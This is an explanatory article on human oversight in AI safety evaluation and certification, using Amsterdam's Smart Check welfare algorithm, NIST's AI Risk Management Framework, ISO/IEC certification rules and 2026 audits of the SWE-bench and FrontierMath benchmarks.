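# Human oversight in AI safety evaluation and in risk management standards

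## What does human oversight mean when an AI system is evaluated for safety?

In the safety evaluation of an AI system, "human oversight" usually means the work of choosing the tests, interpreting the results and taking responsibility for the decision. The tests are meant to find out whether and how the system could cause harm. Developers evaluate chatbots this way before release, and public bodies evaluate software that helps them decide on benefits or medical care.

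Human oversight can refer to two jobs. Operational oversight means monitoring an AI system in use, with the power to override or stop it. Evaluation review means checking how evaluators carried out a safety evaluation, what they found and what follows from it. A city can have attentive employees monitoring every screen even if nobody checked the tests it relied on when it adopted the system.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups the ways of checking an AI system under the abbreviation TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) defines evaluation broadly, as determining by a documented method whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, which uses a fixed, repeatable procedure to measure a particular property. Verification means checking that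 developers built what the specification called for. Validation means checking that the result suits its intended use, which requires knowledge of the user and the setting.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Published guidance divides evaluation in different ways. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces a voluntary draft on language models, lists three parts: choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) has a four-stage method for designing custom assessments. The process is easier to explain in six steps: choosing the risks, building the tests, running them, grading the outputs, interpreting the results and deciding on release.

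Amsterdam went through all six with Smart Check, a machine-learning model that picked out welfare applications for closer investigation. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports reconstructed the story from the city's code, documents and results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model scored each application on 15 pieces of information. Every application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. A flag did not by itself lead to rejection.

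**Choosing the risks.** The city wanted to investigate fewer people and to reject a higher share of those it did investigate. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and "bias" had to become a number before anyone could test for it. Lighthouse Reports shows how much hangs on which number, using the first version of the model:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
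|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every line except the last, where it looks biased against Dutch applicants. When groups differ in their true rate of faulty applications, a developer generally cannot equalise all these measures at once. Testing could not determine which one to equalise, so Amsterdam had to choose. It chose the false positive share, reasoning that a groundless investigation hurts the person investigated and that this burden should fall evenly across groups.

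When **building the tests**, evaluators decide what the system will face and what counts as a right answer. Amsterdam used real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Evaluators of language models more often start from a benchmark, an existing set of questions or tasks. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to tune their prompts on different items from the ones used for the reported score. Without that split, they measure how well they fitted their prompts to the test items. The network's rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation.

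Running the evaluation is nearly trivial for a scoring model. More can go wrong with a language model, which may find the benchmark's answers online or misread an instruction in a way that doesn't show in the average score. The Network therefore recommends doing small trial runs, keeping complete logs, and having people read the transcripts (the full records of individual runs), especially those of failed or odd runs.

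**Grading the outputs.** Amsterdam's investigators re-examined the applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, and sorted the justified flags from the mistaken ones. Their judgement was the standard for assessing the model, but the city admitted that its labels for "investigation-worthy" were open to subjective interpretation. Rechecking only the flagged applications also cannot show which faulty ones the model missed. With language models, another model often does the grading, and the Network wants people to check that model's grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

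**Interpreting the results.** The model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners. The developers reweighted the training data, which closed most of that gap. However, the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

**Deciding on release.** The city judged the corrected model good enough for a live pilot, which ran from June to August 2023. During the pilot, the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. The number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation would find a real problem barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

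In NIST's terms, the model failed validation in the pilot because it did not do the job the city wanted it for. What the earlier evaluation got wrong is less clear. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which would explain the extra investigations, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. NIST treats evaluation results as valid only for a limited time, because an AI system's surroundings change and sometimes the system does too.

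### The people in it

A test subject is someone whose behaviour with the system is part of what evaluators measure. In a human uplift study, for example, volunteers attempt a task with and without an AI model, and evaluators compare how far they get. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a NIST programme that combines feedback from human testers with annotations by experts. The experts are graders who decide whether an output was right, wrong or dangerous. In Amsterdam's pilot, the applicants whose real claims went through the model were also test subjects, though their participation was less voluntary.

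A reviewer who took no part in the evaluation checks the finished work, asking whether the tests fitted the risks, whether the graders were reliable and whether the conclusion goes further than the data. No evaluation brings risk to zero, so an official or executive with the authority to say no then has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable and, if so, sign the decision to accept it. After release, an overseer deals with the system as it runs.

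One person can hold several of these roles. According to reporting republished by the Pulitzer Center, a team of fraud investigators and data scientists spent years on Smart Check. City investigators also graded its flags before the pilot. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the official public list of government algorithms, an employee of the city's enforcement department checks the flagged applications once the system is in use. So one profession serves as builder, grader and overseer. This has advantages, since investigators know things about welfare files that data scientists don't, but a blind spot common to investigators could go unnoticed at all three stages.

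### Operational oversight and evaluation review

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers, gives the fullest recent definition of operational oversight. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns particular people to monitor a system's operation and outputs, and to intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm rarer or less severe.

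They separate a task layer (the AI system, its users and the organisation around them) from an oversight layer that monitors it, and they divide the oversight layer by what people can do in it. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops a single output before it does damage, as when an investigator drops a groundless welfare case. In systemic oversight, someone follows results over days or weeks and has the system retrained or the work rearranged. For example, an analyst might notice after three months that the system wrongly flags women more often than men. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

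Systemic oversight resembles evaluation review because both use aggregate figures, but the analyst monitors the system, while the reviewer examines a body of evidence and the claim it is meant to support. The reviewer can send the tests back, narrow the claim or advise against release, but cannot help an applicant whose file has just been mishandled. The overseer can help that applicant, but usually has no way to know whether the original tests were any good.

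The two jobs meet when a safety claim depends on an overseer. Suppose a developer concedes that its assistant wrongly flags 100 claims a month and argues that this is acceptable because an employee will catch 90 of them. The claim is then about a pair, and the number that matters is

remaining errors = errors of the system × (1 − share that the overseer catches).

If the employee catches 40 mistakes, 60 get through instead of 10, which is six times the promised harm with the same software. Testing the assistant alone cannot reveal this. Evaluators have to include the overseer in the test, with the workload, screen and information that the job will offer. They also have to count the correct outputs that the overseer overturns, since Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight can introduce new errors.

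The information a reviewer receives matters as much as the reviewer. Amnesty International found that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a civil servant had to review each person the system marked as a fraud risk, but received no explanation of the high score. A trial run with a few civil servants and some deliberately wrong scores would probably have exposed this weakness in an afternoon.

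### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop takes part in each decision, while a human on the loop monitors the decisions a system makes by itself and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026) find that these terms are used loosely, so in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* they redefine them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them.

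The practical test is what happens when the person does nothing. If software needs an employee's approval to reject someone, inaction blocks the rejection, but if the employee only has ten minutes to object, inaction lets it through. The result can differ between outputs of the same system. Smart Check could not reject anybody without a human decision, which puts a person in the loop for rejections. But during the pilot it fully replaced the earlier screening by staff, so a score below 0.56 counted as "do not investigate" without anyone's approval.

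Baum and Laux argue persuasively that requiring a person to approve every case is not always the safer arrangement. Someone who clicks "approve" each time without looking is necessary to the process but does not oversee it. For them, an overseer is a person on the loop who has the preparation and the position to monitor consciously and to intervene. This is how they read the requirement for effective oversight in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. They think a person who must both run a process and oversee it risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Part of their remedy is to change the organisation by adding a second overseer, independent of the front line, who looks at the overall pattern.

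Baum and Laux apply these terms only to systems in use, but their question is also relevant to release decisions. A reviewer is a gate if the developer needs their signature before launch, but at best a switch if they receive the report only for information, with the launch date already fixed.

### Frameworks, standards, laws, certificates and audits

Whether anyone has to act on a reviewer's findings depends on the kind of document the review is based on. A voluntary framework offers organised advice. The best-known American example, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, is not binding by itself, but an organisation can adopt it as internal policy or agree by contract to follow it.

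A technical standard is more formal but voluntary, though people often mistake it for law. A handbook for trade officials from the American National Standards Institute, ANSI (2022), cites the World Trade Organization's definition of a standard as a document from a recognised body containing rules or guidelines "with which compliance is not mandatory". Mandatory requirements are called technical regulations. Drafts also become standards largely outside government. NIST plans to hand its testing draft to the private-sector committee that represents the United States in the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. If that subcommittee takes it up, NIST will have no more say over the text than any ordinary contributor. Standards gain force when a buyer writes one into a contract or a legislature refers to one in a statute.

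*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the White House budget office's instructions, which set minimum risk practices that federal agencies must follow before using AI. In its entry on *Memo 25-21* (2025), the policy database AGORA classes the current memorandum as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector, so it affects a company mainly when the company wants to sell to an agency.

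Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows that something meets stated requirements. The British standards body BSI counts testing, inspection and certification among its forms, and a first, second or third party may carry it out. The first party is the provider itself, so "the system has passed a conformity assessment" can mean that its maker checked it. Certification is a narrower term, and IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from a since-closed international forum for accreditation, repeats the ISO/IEC definition of it as a third party's attestation about products, processes, systems or persons. In the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), an attestation is a statement based on a decision after a review, and it gives no legal guarantee by itself. A certificate doesn't oblige anyone to buy or release anything, but it matters because a law, a customer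 or an insurer may require one.

An audit is a systematic examination in which someone gathers evidence and compares it with set criteria. It may lead to a certificate or only to a report. Lighthouse Reports' work on Smart Check was a kind of outside audit, with typical limits. Data protection law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so they designed the tests, and the city of Amsterdam ran them and returned totals. This required some trust in the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Amsterdam also did not have to act on the findings, and by the time the journalists published, it had shelved the model based on its own evidence.

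## Why does certifying an AI system as safe call for human review?

International standards require an organisation that issues certificates to have someone outside the evaluation review the evidence before it certifies anything. This rule is the strongest basis for requiring human review. Amsterdam, by contrast, was free to ignore the journalists who audited Smart Check. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from NIST does not provide a basis for requiring review either. According to Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, NIST does not certify organisations or products against the framework, and any advertised "NIST AI RMF certification" is a private training certificate.

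### The rule for certification bodies

ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run part of its work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025).

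For products, ISO/IEC 17065 separates evaluation, review and decision. At least one person who took no part in the evaluation must review all the information and results. European Accreditation, the association of the national bodies that check certifiers, dealt with a borderline case in *Question 37.6 Independency of reviewer* (2019). A supervisor who only watched an audit may review the report on it, but one who advised the audit team may not, presumably because they would be reviewing some of their own work. Someone outside the evaluation must also make the decision, but a note to the standard, reproduced in European Accreditation's *Question 42.3 Participation of clients in the committees in charge of decision* (2021), lets the same person review and decide. The minimum is therefore two people, one who evaluates and one who reviews and decides.

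NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reprints the clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. These require that the people who grant or refuse a management system certificate be different from those who carried out the audit. Before they decide, the certification body must confirm that the auditors supplied enough information, that the client has corrected every major failing, and that its plan for the minor ones is acceptable.

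The rules also cover financial incentives, though less directly. European Accreditation's *Question 34.4 Conflicts of Interest* (2017) describes a sales agent who earns €100 for each new client and another €500 if the client keeps its certificate through the first cycle. No clause forbids salespeople from auditing, but European Accreditation concluded that this agent can neither audit the clients he brought in nor decide on their certification, because he profits from a favourable result.

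A management-system certificate normally runs for three years, with a smaller surveillance audit in each of the first two. The review requirements leave a gap after these audits, because the certification body may keep the certificate in force on the lead auditor's judgment alone. It must have a system for referring serious problems to other qualified staff, and it must monitor its auditors' reports, but if an audit finds no serious problems, nobody else has to review the individual case.

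All these clauses assign the work to "persons", but what they protect is independence. ISO and IEC published the two older standards in 2012 and 2015, when using software to review an audit report was hardly realistic, so the drafters had little reason to explain why the reviewer should be human. The standards also bind only those who issue certificates, and not every developer needs a certificate.

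### What an AI management certificate covers

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, applies to an organisation. The auditors first study the design of the organisation's management system, then check whether the organisation has put the design into practice and follows its own policies. They must conduct interviews, observe processes and read records, none of which tests a model. Before the audit, the client may declare material such as source code or raw data too sensitive to show, and the certification body then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without it. Because the auditors work from samples, they must tell the client that their conclusions are uncertain.

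So a developer could in principle follow a sound procedure for testing its models, record a bad result, accept the risk and release a dangerous model while still meeting all the requirements for its certificate.

The certification rules, as reprinted by NABCB, are evidently meant to keep people from mistaking certification of an AI management system for approval of a product. Every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The client may not print the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or suggest that the certifier has approved a product. A note adds that a management-system audit is not an audit of legal compliance either.

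A product certificate is closer to what a buyer wants to know, because it concerns the system itself. But it shows only that the system met the requirements someone wrote, on the tests someone chose. If a test is bad, the certificate is unreliable even if the certifier followed the procedure carefully.

### A test may not measure what it claims to measure

The most practical argument for having people examine an evaluation is that grading software applies the criteria it is given and cannot show that those criteria are wrong. Three audits in 2026 give an idea of how often well-regarded tests are defective.

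Two of the audits cover the programming benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which give a language model real software problems and run automatic tests on the code it writes. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). The third audit covers FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted and that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Its corrected edition is *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

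| Benchmark | What the audit covered | How people and software shared the work | Defective problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems | At least six engineers judged each problem, and another team rechecked every defect they reported | At least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks, of which a software filter picked out 286 | AI agents investigated the 286 and a researcher made the final judgement; separately, five engineers judged each task | 200 by the first route, 249 by the second, or about 30% of the 731 |
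| FrontierMath | 350 problems | An AI-assisted review flagged errors, with a thorough human review to follow | 42% |

The percentages are not comparable. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, which made defects more likely among them. The audit found defects in 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, and that is a minimum because it left out the other 362. The SWE-bench Pro estimate likewise omits any defects the filter missed in the 445 tasks it let through. The FrontierMath figure covers the whole collection, in which Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

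In one defective programming problem, the task was to make a tool read the type hints in Python code. The hidden tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name was not in the task description, so a programmer could fix the tool perfectly and still fail by giving the function another name. OpenAI found tests that required such unstated details in 35.5% of the audited problems. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

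Errors of this kind make a model look less capable than it is. When an evaluator is testing for a dangerous ability, they make the model look safer than it is, which is more serious than an unfair result when a customer compares coding assistants.

Other defects push the score up. Some tests in SWE-bench Pro were so incomplete that unfinished work could pass. In the case of SWE-bench Verified, models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks checked for a parameter that the task did not clearly require, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. The automatic grader recorded a success, and only someone who asked how the model had succeeded would have discovered the problem.

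All three are capability tests, which measure what a model can do and not whether it will cause harm, so they are not direct evidence about the quality of tests for, say, dangerous medical advice. They are still connected to safety. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI described autonomous software work as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. In its later audit, OpenAI conceded that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Programming and mathematics are comparatively easy to grade, so tests of manipulation or deception, where experts may disagree on the right answer, probably have at least as many defects, but these audits cannot settle that.

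How much a defect matters depends on the decision. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly intact. The errors therefore mattered little to someone who only wanted to know which model was best. But a safety decision often depends on whether one model crosses a fixed threshold, so an error that affects all models equally can still reverse the outcome.

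Human review can miss defects in a test before it is used. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, at least 82 of which were defective. The 2026 auditors worked in larger groups, but they also had information the earlier reviewers lacked, because they started from the problems that a strong model kept failing. This is a reason to review a test again once results come in, particularly when the results are odd.

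### Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable

Suppose a perfect test shows that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 50,000. Whether to release the chatbot still depends on how bad the advice is, who receives it, what those people would otherwise have done, and whether they agreed to take the risk. More testing can make an estimate of the rate more precise, but somebody still has to decide whether the rate is low enough.

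The certification standards take the same approach to risks in certification itself. If a certification body cannot remove a conflict of interest entirely, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the body's top management to review the remaining risk and decide whether it is acceptable, and the clause gives no formula for that decision.

Sometimes it works well for people to make the value judgement once, write it down as a threshold and leave the rest to software. Nobody can then relax the limit after seeing an inconvenient result. But a threshold covers only what the people who set it thought of. For instance, Amsterdam's chosen measure of fairness did not determine whether a smaller gap for non-citizens was worth a larger one for full-time parents.

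People who bear a risk can reasonably ask who accepted it on their behalf and by what authority. A language model could recommend whether to certify an AI system as safe, perhaps with better reasoning than a tired committee, but good reasoning would not give it the authority to accept the risk for them.

But an engineer at a certification body has no obvious right to decide how much danger the public should tolerate either. The engineer can explain what the evidence implies and how uncertain it is. The acceptable level of danger is for whoever has a mandate to decide, which may be a legislature, a regulator or a hospital's management. The argument therefore shows that people must make the decision, but not whether the technical reviewer should be one of them.

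### Someone has to answer for it

A certificate is useful to a buyer partly because someone is accountable for it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to be a legal entity that courts can hold responsible, and to keep authority over its own decisions. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that an authorised person must sign the certificate. It also requires insurance or an equivalent arrangement, with cover in proportion to the clients' turnover.

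Liability is a weaker argument for human review than it first appears, because liability by itself requires a responsible organisation but not a human reviewer. Software has no assets to lose and no licence that an authority could withdraw, but its owner has both, and a company can be fully liable for a decision that no employee looked at.

The better version of the argument is that a person who may have to defend a decision before a regulator or a court has a reason to read the report first, and can later explain why a doubtful result seemed tolerable. Injured people can then challenge that explanation. But this works only if the person understood the evidence and could have refused approval. Holding the uninformed reviewers in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal responsible would have punished them without improving the decisions.

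The rules for AI certificates partly prevent this. According to NABCB, anyone who reviews an audit report needs an education equivalent to university level, four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year with AI systems. They also need auditing experience and at least 24 hours of relevant training. The person who makes the final decision may have less specialised knowledge if a different employee reviewed the report. That person can still answer for the procedure, but has to rely on the reviewer's judgment of the substance.

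Signing off also carries less responsibility than it may seem to. Certifiers must hold insurance, but a note in ISO/IEC 42006 limits the required cover to damage from breaches of organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001 and expressly excludes product liability. A certifier's policy may therefore not pay someone harmed by a certified company's chatbot.

### A second look catches errors of the first

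In management-system certification, the review before the decision is the only time anyone besides the auditor makes a technical judgement. *Trust but verify*, by the International Code Council, an American publisher of building codes, therefore calls this review the certifier's "last firewall". European Accreditation explains that accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, must also separate those who assess from those who decide.

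The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. If the first examiner misses 30% of the defects and the second would also miss 30%, then

share that both miss = 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09.

If one reviewer misses 30 of 100 defects, a second reviewer who also misses 30% would leave 9. This calculation holds only if the two make their mistakes independently, and reviewers seldom do. They often have the same training, and the second may see only what the first wrote down.

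In certification, for example, the file that goes to the decision-maker contains at least the audit report, comments on the failings, some confirmations and the auditors' recommendation. If half of the 30 missed defects left no trace in that file, a reviewer who catches 70% of the visible ones finds about 10 of the 15, and roughly 20 defects remain. The second look helps, but much less than in the simple calculation. The recommendation may reduce the benefit further, because the reviewer learns the expected answer before forming an opinion.

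OpenAI tried to avoid this in its audit of SWE-bench Pro. The engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before seeing the software's analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, while the AI agents and the researcher who supervised them identified 200. Most of the difference in defect categories came from tests that were too lenient, which the engineers named as the main defect in 9.4% of the benchmark and the other group in 4.1%. The engineers may have noticed more real defects, or they may have been too strict. There was no independent list of broken tasks to check either group's results against.

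### The case against human review

The clearest drawback of human review is the time it takes. For one benchmark, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, for a total of 5,097 reviews, and six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, for at least 828 more. Models can improve a lot in the meantime. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A thorough review can easily finish after the model it covers has been replaced.

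People are also inconsistent. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* explains that, without common rules on competence, organizations could receive vastly different audit outcomes depending on the auditor. Common rules reduce this variation but don't eliminate it. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers were trained on the same list of defects, but OpenAI still needed a procedure for handling their disagreements. The engineers' labels overlapped with the AI-assisted labels in 74% of the cases where the AI-assisted labeling had assigned a category.

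Perhaps the most serious objection is that human review can make matters worse by leading people to trust a bad test. OpenAI presented SWE-bench Verified as "human-validated", and it became a standard measure in announcements of new models. For a year and a half, the word "Verified" gave readers a reason not to examine it further. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew that recommendation after the July audit. A management-system certificate creates the same risk when a buyer mistakes it for approval of a product.

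Computers can check some properties better than people can. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, lets a computer verify each step of a proof without the lapses of a human reader. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems that includes only those whose solutions a computer can verify, so that nobody has to read every AI-written proof. Requiring a person to repeat such a check would waste their time.

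But the computer checks a proof of the statement it is given, and somebody has to make sure that statement is the intended one. Epoch AI had AI translate 18 of the 68 problems in another collection into Lean and reviewed the translations itself. It warned that errors might remain because its staff were not experts in Lean. In NIST's terms, the computer does the verification, but validation is still needed. Validation may be quick for a mathematical conjecture, but nobody has a complete specification of "this assistant is safe for teenagers" to give the computer.

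These objections weaken some of the four arguments more than others. The argument from defective tests remains strong because automatic grading caused many of the defects. But people may need AI's help to find them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, even though experts had contributed and vetted them all. People are most clearly needed to say what a test was supposed to measure and to judge whether a flagged defect is real.

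A second review is useful mainly because it is independent of the first. A different AI model with access to the raw evidence might well catch more than a colleague of the auditor who reads only the summary. Accountability requires a responsible organisation and someone who can explain decisions and refuse certification, but that person does not have to inspect every output.

The objections are weakest against the argument about acceptable risk. If human review is slow and inconsistent, that is a reason to give decision-makers better evidence and clearer criteria, not to let the software decide how much harm other people should put up with.

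## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework say about human oversight?

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to decide who oversees an AI system, assess whether the oversight works, and involve people other than the system's developers in evaluating it. It leaves each organisation to decide how many errors an overseer has to catch, how many cases one person can handle, what a reviewer must know, and which test results should stop a release.

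In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to write the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. Its central part, the Core, briefly states 72 outcomes that an organisation should achieve. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome, and NIST invites readers to borrow "as many – or as few" of these as they like. Most of NIST's advice on testing human oversight is in the Playbook, so an organisation can adopt the framework without following that advice.

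### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups its outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For example, a hospital might be considering software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, with a nurse who can change the ranking.

Under Govern, the hospital writes its AI policies, assigns responsibilities, trains staff and decides how much risk it will accept. These arrangements apply to all its AI systems. Under Map, it describes what this particular system is for, who will use it and who could be hurt by a wrong ranking. It should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests the software before introducing it and regularly afterwards. Under Manage, it uses the results to decide whether to adopt the software, which risks to reduce or accept, and what to do when something goes wrong.

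NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern and then move to Map, but it lets them choose the order and select only some of the outcomes. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF without having done anything about human oversight.

The outcomes describe a finished state. Map 1.5, for example, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented", which does not specify who determines them. To put such an outcome into practice, an organisation has to assign the work to someone and produce evidence that it was done.

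### Roles, information and training for overseers

Several provisions deal with operational oversight. Govern 3.2 covers policies that define and distinguish people's roles in overseeing AI systems and in "human-AI configurations", which are arrangements of people and AI that can range from fully manual to fully autonomous. The hospital would need a written policy under which, for instance, the nurse uses the ranking and may change it, while a senior physician monitors the results across all shifts.

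NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook page on this function, recommends distinguishing overseers from users and setting proficiency standards and training for both. The distinction is useful because a nurse who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice that the software underrates stomach pain in older women, while someone who looks at three months of results might notice it.

Under Map 2.2, the hospital documents the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output. The document has to give users enough information to make decisions. It might warn nurses that the developers never tested the software on small children, and that a low score means "no danger sign in the data entered", not "safe to wait". NIST's *Map*, the corresponding Playbook page, also suggests testing people and the system together in near-real conditions and checking whether users understand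 the output correctly. The Dutch civil servants who received a high risk score without an explanation lacked this kind of information.

Map 3.4 concerns the proficiency of the people who operate the system. The hospital would produce a list of the skills needed, a training course and a way to check that staff have learned the material. NIST suggests certification procedures for operating a system within a defined use, though it doesn't say what an examination should cover. It also sensibly suggests that training should build on physicians' knowledge of medicine instead of trying to turn them into data scientists.

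### Map 3.5: defining, assessing and documenting oversight

Map 3.5 deals most directly with oversight. It reads "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented", and adds that this should follow the organisation's own policies under Govern. Defining, assessing and documenting these processes are separate tasks.

**Defining** oversight starts with deciding which features of the system need a person's attention. NIST suggests considering the setting and the already mapped risks. The hospital then writes the procedure. For example, the nurse compares every ranking with her own impression of the patient, may move a patient up without asking anyone, and must call a physician before moving a patient down. "A nurse reviews all rankings" is a much weaker definition because it leaves out what she compares and what she can change.

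The Playbook is far more demanding than the Core about assessing human oversight. For critical systems, high-stakes settings and high-risk systems, NIST writes that "it is of vital importance to evaluate risks and effectiveness of oversight procedures" before deployment. It suggests evaluating oversight practices for "validity and reliability" and testing them again after extensive changes.

NIST doesn't explain what validity and reliability mean for oversight. In measurement, a valid procedure measures what it is supposed to measure, and a reliable one gives consistent results. For the hospital, validity would mean that nurses catch wrong rankings and leave correct ones alone. Reliability would mean that two nurses, or the same nurse at the start and end of a night shift, reach the same conclusion about the same patient.

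The hospital could test validity with 200 past cases whose correct urgency it knows. It gives 40 of them a wrong ranking and has nurses work through all 200 at their normal pace. Suppose they correct 26 of the wrong rankings and change 12 of the right ones. Then

detection rate = 26 ÷ 40 = 65%

wrongful changes = 12 ÷ 160 = 7.5%.

These figures are rough. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 50% to almost 80%. The true rate on the ward may also be lower, since nurses who know they are in a trial probably look more carefully than they would at the end of a long week.

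Map 3.5 includes no standard for judging whether 65% is good enough. The Core also doesn't specify that "assessed" means tested. A committee that reads the procedure and finds it reasonable has arguably assessed it, so a hospital can report achieving the outcome whether it tested the procedure with planted errors or only discussed it in a meeting.

For **documenting**, NIST lists questions that the organisation can answer in writing. They cover people's roles and delegated authority, how the organisation checks that staff have the necessary skills and resources, and how it tested the system. The hospital would be wise to include the result of its trial in this record, including the errors that nobody caught, because a description of the procedure alone would be of little use to a later reviewer.

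The remaining suggestions for Map 3.5 are about preparing the overseers. Overseers should receive training material on the system's performance, limitations and known harms, and the relevant people should take part in early tests under conditions similar to real use. NIST also recommends checking that the model's documentation explains its mechanisms understandably, so that overseers can make informed decisions. Developers can write such explanations for a scoring model with 15 inputs, such as Amsterdam's Smart Check. This is much harder for a large language model, because even its developers cannot fully explain how it arrives at an answer.

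NIST was aware that oversight often fails. It warns on the same page that attempts to govern oversight won't be effective without organisational support and ways to hold people accountable. Its reading list for Map 3.5 includes Ben Green's article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. NIST deserves credit for pointing readers to a critic of such policies, but a manager who reads only the Core won't come across his article.

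### Overriding a system and switching it off

Manage 2.4 covers the ability to bypass, disengage or deactivate an AI system that doesn't perform as intended. The hospital would have to produce a working off switch, a list of people who may use it at any hour, and a fallback. The fallback might be the method nurses used before the software, in which case the hospital would have to make sure enough of them still know it.

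NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook page on this function, lists situations that may call for shutting down an AI system, such as when risks exceed the organisation's thresholds or monitoring reveals an imminent danger that staff cannot remedy in time. Afterwards, staff should preserve the evidence, look for the root cause and apply set criteria before they bring the system back.

The organisation chooses the thresholds. If the hospital hasn't chosen any, a nurse who suspects a fault on a night shift has to weigh the disruption of a shutdown against an unquantified risk, and she will probably leave the software running.

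Under Manage 4.1, the organisation carries out a monitoring plan after release. The plan covers how the organisation collects reports from users, how people can appeal against or override an output, and how the organisation handles incidents, changes and the system's retirement. The hospital would keep an incident file, a complaints channel and a record of every ranking that a nurse changed. NIST also suggests repeating the tests after release and sharing information about errors and near misses with other organisations that use similar systems.

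### Appendix C and the Generative AI Profile

In Appendix C, NIST lists issues in the interaction between people and AI that it considered unsettled. The first is the need for clear roles. NIST accepts that some systems, such as a model that improves video compression, may not need human oversight.

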